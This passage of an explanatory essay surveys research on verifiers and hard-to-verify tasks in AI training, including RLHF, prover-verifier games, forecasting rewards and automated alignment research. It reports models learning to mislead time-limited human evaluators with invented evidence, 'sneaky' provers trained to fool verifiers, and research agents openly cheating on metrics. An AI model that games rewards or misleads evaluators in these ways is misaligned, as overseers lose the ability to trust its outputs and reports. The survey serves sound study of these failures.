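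NOPO also depends on reliable rejections. In the simple model above, the verifier rejects 10% of right outputs but no shortcuts, so a method that penalises only rejected outputs would still favour shortcuts.

### Training against human checkers

People make systematic mistakes too, especially when they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reward models trained on human judgements, either of similar answers or of chatbot responses in general, scored the answers. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Other people then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

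| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a change in which problems it could solve. After training, the model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

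The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The main cause was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

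The 2026 experiments with rubrics found a similar gap between reward and quality when the judge was a model. Later work suggests that this gap can appear even if the generator doesn't become more persuasive. When Reddy and Karmakar prompted a model to mislead a judge, the judge's scores did not rise. But they produced large gaps between score and actual quality just by choosing the answers the judge rated highest from a set written without any attempt to mislead, and reinforcement learning makes a similar selection thousands of times.

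Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family with this reward on school mathematics. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

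Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained the generator, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish right from wrong solutions, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles, selected by its prompt. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

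Each new round trains the verifier on the sneaky solutions from the previous one, which expose its weaknesses. Over successive rounds, it took more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

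The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked with verifiers whose training compute was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

The game also requires reference answers, because the rewards for both roles depend on whether a solution is correct. Without them, a correct solution could earn the sneaky reward, and the next verifier would learn to reject it.

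## Where is verification hard in itself?

Better training, a stronger judge or a more careful rubric would prevent many of the verifier errors described so far. But some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain even with a much better verifier. For example, it takes years to find out whether a new diet lengthens people's lives.

### The verifier's law

In July 2025, Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense. Two of his examples differ widely in how verifiable they are: finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, and proposing a healthy new diet.

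| Condition | Packing hexagons | Proposing a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | A smaller outer hexagon is better | People may disagree about how to weigh health against enjoyment |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | A program measures the hexagon at once | A trial takes years |
| Scale: many checks can run at the same time | Thousands | Each trial needs many volunteers |
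| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | The measurement is exact | Exercise, income and other habits also affect health |
| Graded reward: the check ranks solutions | By size | By weight or blood pressure, for example |

Google used the hexagon problem for AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many guesses and builds on the ones that score best. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. A task can be hard to verify in one respect and easy in another. The diet, for example, fails the second condition badly but meets the last one fairly well.

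Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and nearly all of them meet the first four conditions. But he notes that a benchmark without those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so these results don't show how much worse AI does on hard-to-verify tasks.

Wei's condition about noise does not distinguish random errors from consistent ones. The experiments with faulty verifiers showed that consistent errors can do far more harm, so a rough but unbiased check may be more useful than a precise one with a loophole.

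### Practice takes repetition

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds that a task must be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times from the same starting point. His example is using ordinary websites. It's easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop, yet models have improved more slowly at this than at programming.

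Patel thinks one underrated reason is that developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this currently takes a lot of work. Patel also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good training data with images. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), had similarly proposed that a training environment should be resettable, allow many attempts and reward each one automatically.

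Training methods such as GRPO need repetition because they compare several attempts at one task. An election campaign happens only once, so there is no other attempt to compare it with and the model learns nothing. A different algorithm could reward the winning campaign, but it would reinforce thousands of decisions together, including the bad ones. Nobody can rerun the election with one decision changed to find out whether that decision mattered.

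A person can become good at campaigning after a handful of elections, so the need for repetition depends on the learner as well as the task. Patel suggests that a model could work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down at the end. After a thumbs up, the original model would learn to predict what the version with a week's experience would write. Wu and Raghunathan's student similarly learned from a teacher, but that teacher had seen the answer. The experienced model would not have, so it could also pass on any wrong conclusions it drew during the week.

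### Costs, omissions and shared blind spots

Checking an output can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes this problem at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, where researchers had AI agents carry out alignment research. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with a wrong impression of what had happened. A partial check can therefore do some harm by giving the reader unjustified confidence.

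Work done in advance can make verification easier. An answer key makes an exam quick to mark, and thorough tests can replace a slow reading of a program. But both help only with errors their writers anticipated.

Careful testing can miss a problem that the specification leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that engineers in the 1980s and 1990s checked aircraft automation in many ways, including formal verification, but aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. The specification didn't cover whether pilots understood what the autopilot was doing. Researchers from outside the engineering teams, who studied human behaviour, introduced the idea of "mode confusion" to describe this problem. The commenter cites no accident reports, so the example is an illustration more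 than evidence. It shows why a better test of the autopilot would not have helped. Similarly, a language model can judge every listed item correctly and still miss items that aren't on the list.

A checker can also share the author's blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe a model's internal activity in words. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that each had a secret word.

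The models' shared origin was the likely reason they missed the same errors, since an oracle with a different origin could detect each fixation. In other cases, several models may miss the same error in a proof simply because it is hard to find.

### Rewards that arrive later

When an outcome takes time, a developer can have the model state a probability now and calculate the reward once the outcome arrives. A common formula is:

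reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the model's forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest average score by giving the true probability. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model considers two forecasts.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens (30%) | Reward if it doesn't (70%) | Average reward |
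|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The accurate forecast scores slightly better on average. It scores worse in the 70% of cases where the event doesn't happen, but its larger advantage in the other 30% more than makes up for this. Unmodified GRPO would remove that advantage. If these two forecasts form a group, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. The forecast of 20% scores better more often, so training would favour it, and by the same logic would push later forecasts towards zero. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

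Reddy and Karmakar propose using real outcomes in a larger loop. A model would write its reasoning as a series of claims, each with a probability. A second model would predict how the claims will turn out and provide an immediate reward. Once the real outcomes were known, they would determine a further reward and correct the second model.

The correction step was tested on short programs, which can be run to find the real outcome. In the simplest version, each of 60 tasks had a hidden program of four operations, and a candidate program's quality was the share of eight test cases on which its result matched the hidden program's. A simple verifier was trained on 1,000 examples per task to predict this quality from the candidate's text. A single random candidate had an average quality of 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised the average to 0.831, while choosing the one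 the verifier rated highest raised it to only 0.104.

They then ran the 32 candidates that the verifier rated highest out of every 512, and retrained it on the results. Without this retraining, the quality of the selected programs fell from 0.154 to 0.125 over ten rounds. Across their experiments with programs, retraining nearly eliminated the gap between the verifier's scores and actual quality. Results for programs that the verifier currently rated highly were about ten times as useful as results for random ones, probably because they exposed the scoring errors that affected which programs were selected.

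A program gives its result as soon as it runs, so these experiments leave out the delay that makes forecasts hard to verify. If outcomes took six months, the generator could exploit each mistake for six months before it was corrected.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to verify. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. There is about a 60% chance that it won't happen in the next 50 years, and if it doesn't, a model that always forecasts 0% gets a higher reward than one that correctly forecasts 1%. A developer could tell the two models apart by testing them on thousands of similar events, but an unprecedented event has no similar events to test on. For distant events, a developer can train a model on questions that resolve within months and hope that the skill carries over, though the evidence for this would also arrive late.

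Forecasts are even less useful for choosing between plans, because people usually carry out only one of them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, avoid this problem by comparing research proposals with later publications. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and measured how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This measures how well a model predicts what researchers will publish, which may differ from how well it judges research, because a good proposal that nobody else thought of would get a low score.

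### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experts' opinions of proposals instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

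Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements they made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices.

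The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Another 17% came from misreading a proposal, and 9% from one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work. Careful reading would prevent the misreadings, but only experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, and experiments could not determine how much novelty should count.

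Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, choosing the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, and only Fable 5 was clearly distinguishable from chance. Even its result is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time, a pattern that guessing would not usually produce.

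Some of the failures were systematic. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. This implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question. Both people and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 points.

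Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE is too small to rank the models. With 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about 10 points in either direction, and the uncertainty is greater still because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. The experts' choices may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. One reader on LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The same reader thought Fable 5 had used too little reasoning. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that current models can replace experts in choosing proposals, but it doesn't show that they lack the ability under better conditions.

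### When experiments supply the score

AI has done much better at alignment research when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind had a benchmark, and the agents proposed a training method, tested it, and used the result to choose what to try next.

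The agents reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the "safety gap" on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

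An agent that tries many methods on one benchmark may find a method that exploits the benchmark. The researchers therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods still worked, which makes simple exploitation unlikely, but all these tests measure behaviour that people already know how to describe.

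These agents did not necessarily have better judgement than the people. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 2% chance of working, and the agent can test 150 of them. It then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, while a person who can test only eight ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 57% chance. With a reliable measurement, an agent can make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas, because it doesn't need to know in advance which ones are good. In TASTE, the models had to choose without testing anything.

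*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. This separates the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of real time, which makes it harder for a model to rely on running many experiments.

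The study measures skill by how little computing a model's experiments need to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain margin.

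Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores continued to double about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly near the end of a run, because a model that does slightly better may then match the expert's final score much earlier and so appear far more efficient.

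TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a worthwhile one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, examined both choosing questions and designing studies in political economy, comparing models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the contrast between TASTE and TasteVal, though the subject is different.

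### Handing alignment research to AI

AI developers hope to use AI to do much of the work needed to make later systems safe. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, LessWrong, 2026) proposes starting with "number-go-up" tasks, in which anyone can measure the result, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. People would still choose the measurements, interpret surprising results and work out what could go wrong. They would also have to judge whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models, which is hard to measure.

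Metrics can also fail to capture the purpose of the research, as the researchers often found in the alignment tasks they ran at Arcadia Impact. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise the score, and the researchers could not easily predict when. Reducing deceptive answers on a benchmark is useful, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model is safe also needs to know whether the benchmark includes the kinds of deception that matter.

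Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They focus on the overall safety assessment, which combines many research results into a judgement about the next generation of AI. The results may share assumptions and methods, and the agents that produce them may share weights and training data. They point out that the assessment can then be wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong.

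Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency in a new model. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, they will all miss it in at least one case in 20. Someone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150. More studies from the same agents would make the assessment look stronger but would not reduce this risk much.

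Human researchers also share assumptions, but automation could make this problem worse because the number of results may grow much faster than people's ability to review them. It could also shift research towards tasks that can be measured well, even when the largest risks lie elsewhere. Ideally, developers would choose research directions by their likely effect on those risks, which is close to the judgement that TASTE examines.

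### Is verifiability only a matter of degree?

Benjamin Todd expects these difficulties to cause only a short delay in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026). He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that standard training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check but take longer, and that skills learned on easier tasks carry over. He estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on such tasks, and points out that a model can be worse at a skill and still be improving at it quickly.

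Conceptual reasoning is one of his best examples. If the trend since 2023 continues, then in the first half of 2028 models will rate the philosophical arguments in LMCA as well as human experts do. He reports similar progress on a test in which models comment on notes about alignment research. In law, GPT-5.4 could not complete any task in a demanding benchmark in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of them by November.

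Some of his other evidence is about whether people like or buy AI writing. Readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time, and books that are more than a quarter AI-written account for about 10% of book revenue. This is weaker evidence about skills such as legal or scientific judgement, where people can approve of a wrong answer without noticing the error, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found.

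Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Todd's claim is about the rate of improvement, so this result doesn't contradict it.

TASTE is a more direct challenge, since even models that did very well on other tests scored near chance on it. Todd allows that research taste may be improving more slowly than other skills, and TASTE could easily miss slow progress, because detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 400 independent pairs and TASTE has 92. Todd cites TasteVal as evidence that research taste is improving fast. TasteVal is good evidence of this for designing experiments, but the model receives a measured result after each experiment, and the recent acceleration appears in only one of the two ways of measuring progress.

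Todd's survey of skills is also biased against those that are hardest to check, because nobody can chart progress on a skill until someone finds a way to score it. LMCA needed experts to rate more than a thousand critiques, and nobody has a comparable set of correct judgements about which safety research will matter in ten years.

His argument about degree is strongest when the obstacle is cost, delay or random noise, because more money, time or samples can then produce a better check. It is weaker when the verifier misses the same errors as the generator, and it has little force when the outcome arrives after the decision that depends on it.

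Todd thinks more efficient learning algorithms could speed up progress, and that AI might discover them in as little as a year, because finding them is probably a verifiable task. Patel's objection would largely no longer apply to a model that could learn from a handful of election campaigns, but the model would still need the results of those campaigns. If a safety method has to work in a far more capable system, the first clear result could be the failure the method should have prevented.
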